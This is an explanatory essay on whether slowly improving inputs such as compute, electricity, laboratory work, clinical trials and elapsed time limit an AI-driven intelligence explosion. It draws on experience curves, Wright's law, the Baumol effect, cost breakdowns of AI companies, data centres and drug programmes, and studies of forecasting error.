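# Which inputs to automated AI research improve slowly, and whether they limit an intelligence explosion

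## Improvement curves, automated research and the Baumol effect

Automated AI research is research on AI systems that AI itself carries out: an AI system proposes a change to a model, writes the code, runs the experiment and interprets the result. It already happens on some scale. By the estimate in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. (Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the figure is rough.)

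If AI keeps getting better at improving AI, progress might speed up without further human effort. But research also needs computer chips, electricity, robots, laboratories and clinical trial volunteers, and these get cheaper at very different rates, some hardly at all. Economists have long studied how one slowly improving part affects the whole, using tools that come partly from studies of aircraft manufacturing in the 1930s and the performing arts in the 1960s.

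### Experience curves

Most goods get somewhat cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. For a few technologies, the cost of one unit falls by about the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. This relation between unit cost and cumulative production is called an experience curve, and the percentage is the technology's learning rate. The engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern for aeroplanes in 1936, so the claim that costs behave this way is called Wright's law.

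Solar panels are the usual example. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives the price of a panel as $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, while the world's cumulative capacity rose from 0.3 megawatts to about 579,000, nearly 21 doublings. Studies of solar panels put the learning rate at about 20% on average. The 1976 and 2019 figures alone imply a steeper fall of nearly 24% per doubling (a footnote to the article gives 19.3% for the same numbers because of an arithmetic error).

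Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by the same percentage, but it requires making as many panels as the world has made up to then. A doubling took another 0.3 megawatts in 1976, while the most recent one in the data took almost 290,000 megawatts. The yearly fall in price therefore depends on how fast production can grow, and an industry that cannot expand quickly moves slowly along its curve even if its learning rate is high. Solar panel production grew very fast for 43 years, and the price fell by about 12% a year. A technology's improvement rate is this yearly fall in the price of a fixed amount of function, whatever the cause.

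Lower prices also increase demand for solar panels, so the curve alone does not show that production drives the price down. Our World in Data cites a study by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer that avoided this problem by looking at weapons production in the Second World War, when armies bought more because of the war, not because prices had dropped. Prices fell as production grew, then fell more slowly when demand shrank after the war. Most technologies also have no such curve. Bicycles, fridges and coal power plants have not become exponentially cheaper as the world has built more of them.

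### AI that improves AI

An intelligence explosion is AI progress that accelerates because better AI does better research on AI, which yields still better AI. An AI tool that makes every researcher twice as fast and then stops improving would not cause one, because the pace of progress would jump only once.

Improvements to AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but each improvement in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares these effects in a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the next two doublings take 3 and 4.5 months. Progress continues but keeps slowing,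 which Forethought calls a fizzle. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month, and so on, and progress in the model becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop it well before that. The boundary between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before, which keeps the pace constant.

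Forethought relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which found that image-recognition software doubled in efficiency about 1.4 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress would become explosive at values above 1 and fizzle out at values below 1, and the plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes both outcomes. Epoch also measured effort by counting human researchers, which is a crude proxy for what AI researchers could do on a fixed stock of chips.

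In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates through better algorithms, training methods, data and supporting software alone, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought focuses on this case because people who doubt an intelligence explosion often point to hardware constraints, and a software-only loop doesn't require new chip factories. A wider loop is also possible, in which AI designs better chips, manufacturers produce more of them, utilities build the power supply and robots take over more of the construction. This loop has more ways to grow, but at least at first it can go only as fast as manufacturing and construction allow.

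The software-only loop also depends on physical inputs. Forethought notes that a fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new generation of AI could take months. It considers both obstacles serious but thinks workarounds are plausible, mainly because better algorithms have in the past also reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need. The larger hopes for automated research depend much more on the physical world. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. That technology would include drugs, materials and machines, which somebody has to make and test.

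The best outside evidence on how much AI is already speeding up its own development comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had unusually close access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building its own successors), METR found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the gain to AI and saw no bottleneck yet. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

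### The Baumol effect

In the mid-1960s the Princeton economists William Baumol and William Bowen tried to explain why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. In *Performing Arts* (1966), they noted that productivity across the economy had risen by roughly 2% a year for half a century, while live performance left little room to save labour. Their best-known example, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. Its four players put in three hours of labour in total, and no invention has reduced that figure much, while car factories need fewer hours per car every year.

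Wages push up the price of the quartet while cars get cheaper. Factories can pay their workers more as each worker produces more, and musicians could eventually leave for other jobs, so orchestras have to raise pay too. The factory offsets its higher wages by using fewer hours of labour, which the orchestra can't do. Baumol gave the same explanation some thirty years later in an interview for Harmony's *Symphony Orchestra Economics*, where he said that a half-hour Haydn symphony for 30 musicians still takes 15 hours of labour, as it did in the eighteenth century, while the labour in a car falls by more than 3% a year. Orchestras therefore get more expensive because other industries improve, even if they are well managed.

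Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the observation into a general model. He divided the economy into activities where output per hour rises steadily and activities where it rises only occasionally, and argued that the difference depends on the role of labour. The buyer of an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours went into making it, so manufacturers can keep reducing them. In teaching or live music, the labour is itself what people pay for, and everyone considers a class of 2,000 students worse. Baumol treated the distinction as a matter of degree, since a jet airliner does raise the productivity of a professor who flies from New York to California to give a lecture.

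The Baumol effect is the rise in the slow activity's share of cost and the resulting slowdown in total growth. Suppose half of an economy's workers play concerts and half build cars. Productivity in the car factories grows by 2% a year, concerts never change, and people always want the same number of concerts per car. At the start, total output grows by 1% a year. After 35 years, a car worker produces twice as much, so two thirds of all workers must play concerts to keep the proportions the same, and growth has fallen to about 0.7%. After roughly 115 years, a car worker produces ten times as much, ten workers in eleven are musicians, and growth is below 0.2%.

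Baumol's model counts only wages as costs and assumes equal wages everywhere, so those shares of the workforce are also shares of spending, and the concerts' share of the economy's costs rises from half to nine tenths. Their cost per performance rises, in Baumol's phrase, "without limit". Total growth falls towards the growth rate of the slow activity, which Baumol assumed to be zero. If concerts improved by half a percent a year, total growth would fall towards half a percent. The car factories improve at the same 2% throughout, but their improvement adds less and less to total growth.

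Economists have since applied the argument to research itself. The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a project with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does all the summarising, the project's speed still depends on the pipetting. The essay also imagines an economy that writes opinion pieces and constructs buildings, and estimates that writing a hundred times faster might only double the economy's size. This is roughly the result if each activity starts with half the cost and neither can substitute for the other, because the cost of writing falls almost to zero while the cost of building stays the same. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, whom the essay quotes, say the constraint is "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and the growth models that formalise this treat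 such tasks as weak links.

The pipette example may not last, since laboratories can buy robots, but the argument does not depend on it. The difference with AI is speed. Cars in Baumol's economy took more than a century to become ten times cheaper relative to concerts. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. If thinking and the other inputs to research each took half the budget today, and the other inputs did not improve, the shift that took Baumol's economy a century would take less than a year.

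### When a slow input becomes a bottleneck

If AI makes thinking abundant, the pace of AI research may depend on the inputs that stay scarce. An input is a bottleneck when its limited supply sets the pace of the whole, so that more of anything else adds little. The bottleneck can shift from one input to another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that one of its models found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security project, and that the difficulty in cyber defence then shifted from finding flaws to patching them. The same document mostly argues that AI development is speeding up, but it notes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time and still takes computing power. It lists chip fabrication, the expansion of the electricity grid, and people's capacity to review AI-written code as possible constraints. In *Measuring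 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do, but that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Slow improvement in an input is a reason to suspect a bottleneck but does not establish one, because much depends on the input's share of the budget. Suppose an input accounts for 1% of a project's cost and its price never falls. If everything else becomes ten times cheaper, the slow input still takes only about 9% of the new total. It takes half only when everything else is a hundred times cheaper. A small cost share therefore delays the bottleneck, but the delay may be short because thinking is getting cheaper so fast.

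The same arithmetic explains why a large speedup in one kind of work can produce a much smaller speedup overall. The 2026 forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had made engineering at AI companies about 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Engineering is one part of the labour, labour is one input to better algorithms alongside compute for experiments, and better algorithms are one source of progress among several. METR's later estimate of a doubling is much higher, so those numbers are probably out of date, but gains in engineering are still diluted in this way.

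Companies can also buy more of an input that is not getting much cheaper. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, assumes that researchers and experiment compute (the computing power that runs research experiments) are each "only as useful as the other allows". A company whose researchers had become faster would therefore have a strong reason to give them more compute. After accounting for this, Tadepalli concludes that AI explains less than half of Anthropic's speed-up, compared with METR's figure of 80%. If that is right, part of the reason METR saw no bottleneck is that Anthropic bought enough compute to avoid one, which it can keep doing only while chips are available and it can afford them.

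The drift in Baumol's model happens only if people insist on having the slow activity in the same proportion as before. Otherwise, Baumol found, its output shrinks and may vanish, and growth need not suffer. Large country houses that needed many servants all but disappeared, and hand-worked furniture became a luxury. Similarly, a research team short of computing power may be able to learn what it needs from smaller experiments or a simulation. How much a slow input limits progress depends heavily on how good such substitutes are, which varies by field.

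Elapsed time is easy to miss because prices do not reflect it. Some research steps take serial time, which parallel work cannot shorten, just as eight musicians cannot play the Schubert quartet in half the time that four take. A training run that needs three months delays the next model by three months even if the chips are cheap, and a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many enrol.

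## Listing the inputs and what each costs

To find out which of the five inputs to automated AI research might hold it back, we have to know what each one costs. Cognitive labour comes from staff and increasingly from AI models, which cost money because they run on chips. Companies use experiment compute to test ideas and training compute to produce the models they eventually release. Models also learn from data, which companies buy, license or generate. The fifth input is elapsed time.

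Outsiders know little about how companies divide their money among these inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) searches for published figures on each one. One estimate from 2024 puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. Another suggests that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. Estimates for Chinese companies show similar ratios. The paper found almost no figures for data.

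They found no figures for the compute that runs AI researchers, which is probably the fastest-growing item on the list. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding models inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%.

### How AI companies divide their spending

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. The Anthropic column comes from press reports of the company's own projections, and Epoch calls it somewhat speculative. The percentages below are calculated from Epoch's dollar figures.

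| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with "other") | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Research compute is the largest item at all three companies. But these are shares of total spending, which includes the cost of answering customers' questions, and that is not an input to research. Staff account for about 25% of combined spending on research compute and staff at MiniMax, and 28% at Z.ai. That is close to the older estimate of a third, although both companies also employ people who do no research.

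The 2026 figures are larger and less detailed. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor profile that draws on the company's stock market filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion, so compute and infrastructure made up 56%. Excluding $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations raises the share to 64%. Both percentages combine the costs of research and serving customers.

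OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. If its compute spending triples from 2025 to 2026, in line with the trend Epoch estimates, OpenAI spent around $17 billion on compute in 2025, or half its total spending.

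### The parts of a data centre

Compute is itself made up of several inputs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (May 2026) gives an up-front cost of $38 billion for a typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, and a running cost of $0.9 billion a year. The total cost of ownership is $8.5 billion a year, of which servers make up 60%. This total adds the running cost to a yearly charge for the equipment and buildings, which spreads their purchase price over their years of use and includes the cost of the money tied up. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly charge is 24% of the purchase price for servers and network equipment, and 13% for buildings, which last longer.

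Those figures imply that servers and network equipment cost about $24 billion of the $38 billion, and the building, cooling and electrical systems about $14 billion. Electricity costs only about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total annual cost, assuming, as Epoch does, a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers running at 71% of capacity, and 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads.

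These shares depend heavily on how long the servers last. If owners replace them after three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion, and servers and network equipment account for nearly 80% of it. If owners replace them after seven years, the annual cost is about $7 billion, and servers and network equipment account for close to 60%.

The brokerage Bernstein breaks the up-front cost down further. It estimates that generators and turbines account for about 6%, transformers 5%, and the batteries and other equipment that supply power during outages 4% (reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*).

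### The stages of a drug programme

In drug research, which would be a large part of AI-driven R&D (research in any field where AI does much of the thinking), the physical inputs are laboratory work, animal studies and clinical trials. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010), written mostly by researchers at the drug company Eli Lilly, gives a widely used breakdown of the cost, failure rate and duration of every stage. The shares below are calculated from its figures, which are old, and trials have become more expensive since.

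| Stage | One attempt | Share if nothing fails | Share with failures | Share with failures and waiting | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | $13.5m | 5% | 25% | 38% | 4.5 |
| Preclinical tests, largely in animals | $5m | 2% | 7% | 8% | 1 |
| Phase I trial | $15m | 6% | 15% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Phase II trial | $40m | 15% | 21% | 18% | 2.5 |
| Phase III trial | $150m | 57% | 27% | 18% | 2.5 |
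| Submission and review | $40m | 15% | 5% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Total | $264m | $264m | $873m | $1,778m | 13.5 |

For a single drug that passes every stage, the large phase III trial accounts for more than half the cost. But most drugs fail, and a company has to start about 24 programmes to get one approval. Counting the failures greatly increases the cost of the early stages and raises laboratory work from 5% of the total to 25%. The last set of shares also includes an 11% annual cost of capital, because the company spends money long before it can sell anything. This doubles the total and makes laboratory work the largest item.

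DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, found similar proportions in a survey of drug companies. Work before human trials made up 31% of the cost when failures were included and 43% when waiting was also included, compared with 32% and 46% in the older study. Both studies rely on companies' self-reported data.

The laboratory row combines choosing which molecule to make next with making and testing it, and neither study separates the two. This is a serious gap for someone interested in AI, because AI speeds up the choosing much more easily than the making and testing.

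### Ordering fields by their need for physical inputs

Fields differ in how much of their work needs something other than thinking and computing. Mathematics needs almost nothing else. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the checking software, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Neither the proof nor its verification required anyone to build an apparatus or wait for a sample.

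Software comes next, since a program can run as soon as it is written, though some faults appear only when people use it. AI research needs little laboratory space but a great deal of compute, because testing an idea about training usually means training a model. Chip designers can do most of their work in simulation, but manufacturing the chip then takes months. Materials research requires people or robots to synthesise and measure samples.

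Biology is harder to speed up, because living things grow at their own pace and simulations of them are still poor. AI can still do parts of the work quickly. Sacra describes a project in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system. The system's function is still under investigation.

Medicine depends most on the physical world. In the drug figures above, trials in people account for 63% of the direct cost, including the cost of failures, and 6.5 of the 13.5 years.

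This order largely matches how easily researchers can check a result. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly accelerate in easily checked work, such as coding and much of mathematics, without speeding up the wider economy as much. The order is only a rough guide, though, because every field contains a mixture of tasks. For example, a medical researcher who reanalyses old trial data needs no new patients. Ranking the steps of a particular project is therefore safer than relying on its field.

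### Choices in drawing up the list

Measuring inputs by spending rather than quantity makes it possible to add chips and researchers together, but spending also changes when prices do. Anthropic bought $5 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term contracts, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term capacity. Its spending therefore overstates how much computing power it gained. Correcting for prices is hard because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, no standard price index suits AI research, where the price of compute falls quickly and wages do not.

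Quantities avoid this problem but need a unit. Epoch AI converts the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, using an Nvidia chip that analysts treat as a standard unit of computing power. The choice of unit can change the answer a lot. In Epoch AI's database of the largest data centres, the typical cost is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site. Cognitive labour is even harder to count. Epoch estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier AI agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. A sensible compromise is to use spending to measure each input's share and quantity to measure its growth.

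**Waiting time.** You can price a delay by charging interest, as the drug studies do, or list it separately in months or years. Interest measures what waiting costs the company but doesn't show that some waits can't be shortened at any price, so a list meant to find bottlenecks should also give the time itself. Adding the two together would count the delay twice. Epoch AI tracks data centre construction times through satellite images, permits and company announcements.

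Two inputs belong on separate lines if their prices move at different rates or if one could run short while the other is plentiful. Memory, for example, has risen from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63%, and a single line for chips would hide that change. Data storage is 1% to 1.5% of a data centre's cost and probably doesn't need its own line unless it becomes scarce.

### How the inventory goes wrong

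A small cost share does not prove that an input is unimportant. A company that wants the most research for its money will shift spending between inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit. Cunningham and colleagues derive that each input's share then measures how much a small increase in it would add, so an input with a 5% share seems to offer little. But this holds only for small changes, and only if the company can buy more of the input at the going price.

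Transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage to one the site can use, meet neither condition during a shortage. At 5% of $38 billion, they cost about $1.9 billion. If they arrive six months after everything else, the owner pays about $3.8 billion, twice their price, in capital charges on equipment that nobody can switch on. The owner could avoid most of that loss by ordering the servers last, but the researchers would still wait six months for their compute.

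An input's share of the total cost also changes as other inputs get cheaper. If servers cost a tenth as much and nothing else changed, their share of the data centre's annual cost would fall from 60% to about 13%. The share for the building, cooling and electrical systems would rise from about a fifth to nearly half, and electricity's from 7% to 15%. A list of these shares can be out of date within a couple of years if one of its largest items is quickly getting cheaper.

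A third problem is that a better input can save money elsewhere. In the 2010 drug model, 34% of the drugs that enter phase II pass it. If AI chose molecules well enough to double that figure, companies would need half as many programmes up to that point, and the direct cost of each approved drug would fall by about a third, from $873 million to roughly $576 million. Companies would save less than that if all their laboratory work became free.

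Some inputs are included in others. The price an AI company pays to rent compute already covers electricity, so listing both counts the electricity twice. The research compute line also includes the AI models that do research, so it is easy to mistake growth in cognitive labour for growth in experiments.

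## Measuring how fast an input improves

The faster the items in an inventory of costs get cheaper, the sooner the inventory goes out of date. One calculates an input's improvement rate from its past prices. The arithmetic is easy, but the rate depends heavily on exactly what one prices, and projecting it far ahead is unreliable.

### Choosing a unit

A unit of function has to mean the same thing throughout the series. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes keeping units comparable as a problem across technology forecasting. Electricity is one of the easier cases, since a kilowatt-hour does the same work in any decade, though cleaner and safer power stations have added to the cost of electricity. Television sets are a hard case because measuring price per set counts a large modern screen and a small black-and-white one as the same product, and so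 misses most of the progress.

An input to research should be measured in a unit close to the work researchers want done. For chips, the relevant measure is the price of a given number of operations, not the price of a chip. For DNA sequencing, it is the price per base pair (one letter of the genetic code) read, which *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* tracks through price surveys. For a clinical trial, it is the cost per patient who completes the study. If a fifth of patients drop out, the cost per enrolled patient is a fifth lower than the cost per patient who completes the study.

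AI output has no natural unit, so *The Price of Progress* (2025) fixes a level of performance on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and tracks the price of running a model that reaches it. The measured rate depends heavily on the level chosen. In an analysis that predates its 13-fold estimate, Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

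### Inflation, price and cost

Prices have to be adjusted for inflation. Farmer and Lafond give the price of a watt of solar panels as $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Without adjustment, those figures imply a fall of 9.6% a year. But $256 in 1956 was worth about $1,910 in 2013 money, so the real fall was 12.7% a year. For an input that improves slowly, the adjustment can reverse the direction of the trend. If the price of a laboratory test rises by 2% a year while prices in general rise by 3%, the test is getting about 1% cheaper a year in real terms. The choice of price index matters less when comparing two inputs, because the same correction applies to both.

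Price and cost can also move at different speeds. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues point out in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) that many data series record prices because nobody outside the company knows the unit cost. Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make and sells for $10,000, and the maker then halves its cost but keeps the price because buyers are queuing. A research team buying the chip has gained nothing so far, so the price is the right measure of what limits the team today. The cost shows how far the price could fall once competitors or new factories catch up with demand.

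### Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law

Wright's law makes cost depend on how many units the industry has ever made:

c = c₀ · z^(−α)

Here z is cumulative production, c₀ is the cost of the first unit, and α sets how steeply the unit cost falls. Doubling z multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−α), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−α), and the unit cost halves after 1/α doublings. Engineers also use this formula for products that are still at an early stage. For example, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to magnets and lasers for fusion power plants.

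A learning rate of 20% means 2^(−α) = 0.8, so α ≈ 0.32. The cost then halves after about 3.1 doublings of cumulative production, or roughly 8.6-fold growth.

The generalised Moore's law ignores production and makes cost depend on time:

c = c₀ · e^(−μt)

This formula is named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In it, c₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the rate at which the cost falls. The cost falls by a fraction 1 − e^(−μ) each year, which is close to μ when μ is small. If the cost falls 13-fold in a year, μ ≈ 2.6, which means it drops 92% a year and halves about every three months.

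The two laws give the same cost over time if cumulative production grows exponentially. Substituting z = z₀ · e^(gt) into Wright's law, where g is the growth rate, gives a cost proportional to e^(−αgt). This is the generalised Moore's law with μ = α · g, as the technology theorist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979.

In an industry with a learning rate of 20% whose cumulative production grows by 10% a year, g is ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095, μ is about 0.031, and the cost falls by 3.0% a year. If cumulative production grows by 40% a year instead, g is about 0.336, μ is about 0.108, and the cost falls by 10.3% a year. With the same learning rate, the cost takes nearly 23 years to halve at the slower growth rate and a little over six at the faster one. The table applies the same calculation to other learning rates.

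| Learning rate | α | Doublings to halve cost | Yearly fall at 10% growth | Yearly fall at 40% growth | Yearly fall at 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 13.5 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 6.6 | 1.4% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 3.1 | 3.0% | 10.3% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.51 | 1.9 | 4.8% | 15.9% | 30% |

Real data can fit this relation closely. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues measured α at 0.380 (a learning rate of 23%) and g at 0.318. Their product, 0.121, matches the rate at which the price fell.

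The conversion can also rule out an experience curve as the explanation. At a learning rate of 20%, a 13-fold yearly fall would require cumulative production to grow nearly 2,900-fold every year. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. AI developers, however, keep replacing their designs.

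The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose the industry in the example has been growing by 40% a year and then slows to 10%. Extending the old price trend for ten years gives a 66% fall in cost, but Wright's law gives a fall of only 26%. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, expect solar power to face such a slowdown, because at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under the generalised Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law. They consider it an open question which law forecasts better after such a slowdown.

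If automated research instead set off a boom in building chips or robots, Wright's law would predict that their prices fall faster than the past trend. This prediction assumes that making more units is what lowers the cost.

### Testing the laws on past data

Researchers test these laws by hindcasting: they fit a law only to data from before a chosen past year, then compare its forecast with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tried six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, closely followed by the generalised Moore's law. A formula combining the two fitted past prices well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

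Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Each forecast took the average yearly change over six years of prices and extended it from the latest price. This produced 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time roughly as this formula predicts:

expected squared error ≈ K² · (τ + τ²/m)

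The formula measures the error in the logarithm of the price. K is the typical size of the random year-to-year fluctuation, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term reflects random shocks that accumulate over time. The τ²/m term reflects uncertainty about the trend, and it is the larger term when the forecast extends further ahead than the data goes back. Actual squared errors were about twice what the formula gives, which Farmer and Lafond attribute to good and bad years coming in runs.

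For solar panels, K is about 0.15. With 33 yearly changes, and allowing for those runs, a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about two in either direction. With only five yearly changes, which take six years of data, it is typically off by a factor of about three. The price is forecast to fall by a factor of only 2.7 over those ten years, so six years of data is a poor guide to the price of solar panels a decade later.

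The solar forecast can now be checked. Extending Farmer and Lafond's 10% trend from $0.82 in 2013 gives about $0.30 per watt in 2023, or $0.34 in 2020 money. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual figure at $0.26 in 2020 money, a difference well within the expected error. Across all the technologies, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, although few of the data series are long enough to test this.

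Lafond and colleagues then compared the two laws on 51 of these technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. An earlier test by Alberth found Wright's law far superior, but Lafond and colleagues explain why a large gap is unlikely. Production in most of these industries grows fairly steadily, and adding up past production smooths out the remaining bumps, so cumulative production grows at an almost constant rate. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, note that forecasters don't agree on a best method. When production is growing steadily, the generalised Moore's law is the simpler choice because it doesn't require a production forecast.

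These tests provide little evidence about inputs that barely improve. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose improvement they could not distinguish from zero, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. An input that holds back research may well behave more like those than like the 53 they tested.

### Measuring the parts separately

A single rate for a whole product can hide a part that isn't improving. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that since 1990 the cost of solar panels and the other costs of building a solar farm have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen at all, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. If this continues, the cost of wind power will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap the turbines become. A forecast that extended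 wind power's average past rate would miss this floor. This is the Baumol effect within a single product, and it could also apply to a data centre or an automated laboratory.

To apply Wright's law, forecasters must also decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines this choice for machines that split water to make hydrogen. There are two main kinds, made from different materials. If both share one experience curve, building one kind makes the other cheaper, even if no factory is making it. Chinese and Western manufacturers might also learn separately, and so might the firms that install the machines in each country. Several of these assumptions are defensible, and they lead to widely different forecasts. Atouife and Jenkins recommend trying several to see whether a conclusion holds under each. The same problem arises with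 robots, since it is unclear how much experience making factory arms lowers the cost of making humanoids.

### Common errors

Many data series are too short to establish a trend. Suppose a price falls by 3% a year on average, with random yearly fluctuations of 5%. If the fluctuations are independent, it takes about 11 years of data to distinguish the trend from no change, using the usual margin of two standard errors. With fluctuations of 10%, it takes about 44 years. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data for every technology. The fastest falls in AI prices that Epoch AI found all occurred in the last year of its data, and Epoch AI says it is less clear that these will persist.

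The start and end years also matter, because the average yearly change depends only on the first and last prices. Solar costs rose for a few years in the 2000s, partly because materials became more expensive, so a series ending in those years would understate the long-run rate. Recalculating the rate with different start and end years quickly shows how much it depends on them.

When production grows smoothly, the data cannot separate the effect of making more units from the effect of time passing. A learning rate of 20% might partly reflect research that would have happened anyway. Lafond and colleagues show that the learning rate is easier to estimate when production growth fluctuates a lot, but such fluctuations are rare in their data. An improvement rate avoids this problem because it measures how fast an input improves, whatever the cause.

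Production records often begin years after an industry does, and leaving out the earlier units can badly distort a learning rate. Suppose records start when a factory is making 100 units a year, production grows by 5% a year, and the price falls by 20% over the ten years on record. If we count only the recorded units, cumulative production rises from 100 to about 1,258, or 3.7 doublings, which implies a learning rate of 6%. But if production had always grown by 5% a year, the factory had already made 2,000 units before the records began. Cumulative production then rose by only 0.6 doublings, which implies a learning rate of 30%.

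Lafond and colleagues make this correction by dividing the first recorded year's production by its growth rate. The correction is largest, and least reliable, for products whose production grows slowly. Milk production improved by only about 2% a year, but cumulative output grew by less than 1% a year, so their estimate implies a learning rate of 83%. For a slow-growing input, the improvement rate is safer to use than the learning rate.

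List prices can hide both shortages and subsidies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. In a shortage, some buyers pay more than the list price and others wait months, but list prices reflect neither. Subsidies make an input seem to improve faster than it does. A company may sell below cost to win customers, or a government may pay part of a factory's bills, and the price can rise again when the subsidy ends.

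Switching suppliers can also look like technical progress. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that Chinese solar panels cost about a sixth as much as panels in protected markets such as Japan. A buyer who switched to the Chinese panels would record a large fall in price even if neither supplier had improved. Records of what buyers paid, which supplier they used and how long they waited are therefore more useful than list prices.

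## Comparing the rate with those of other technologies

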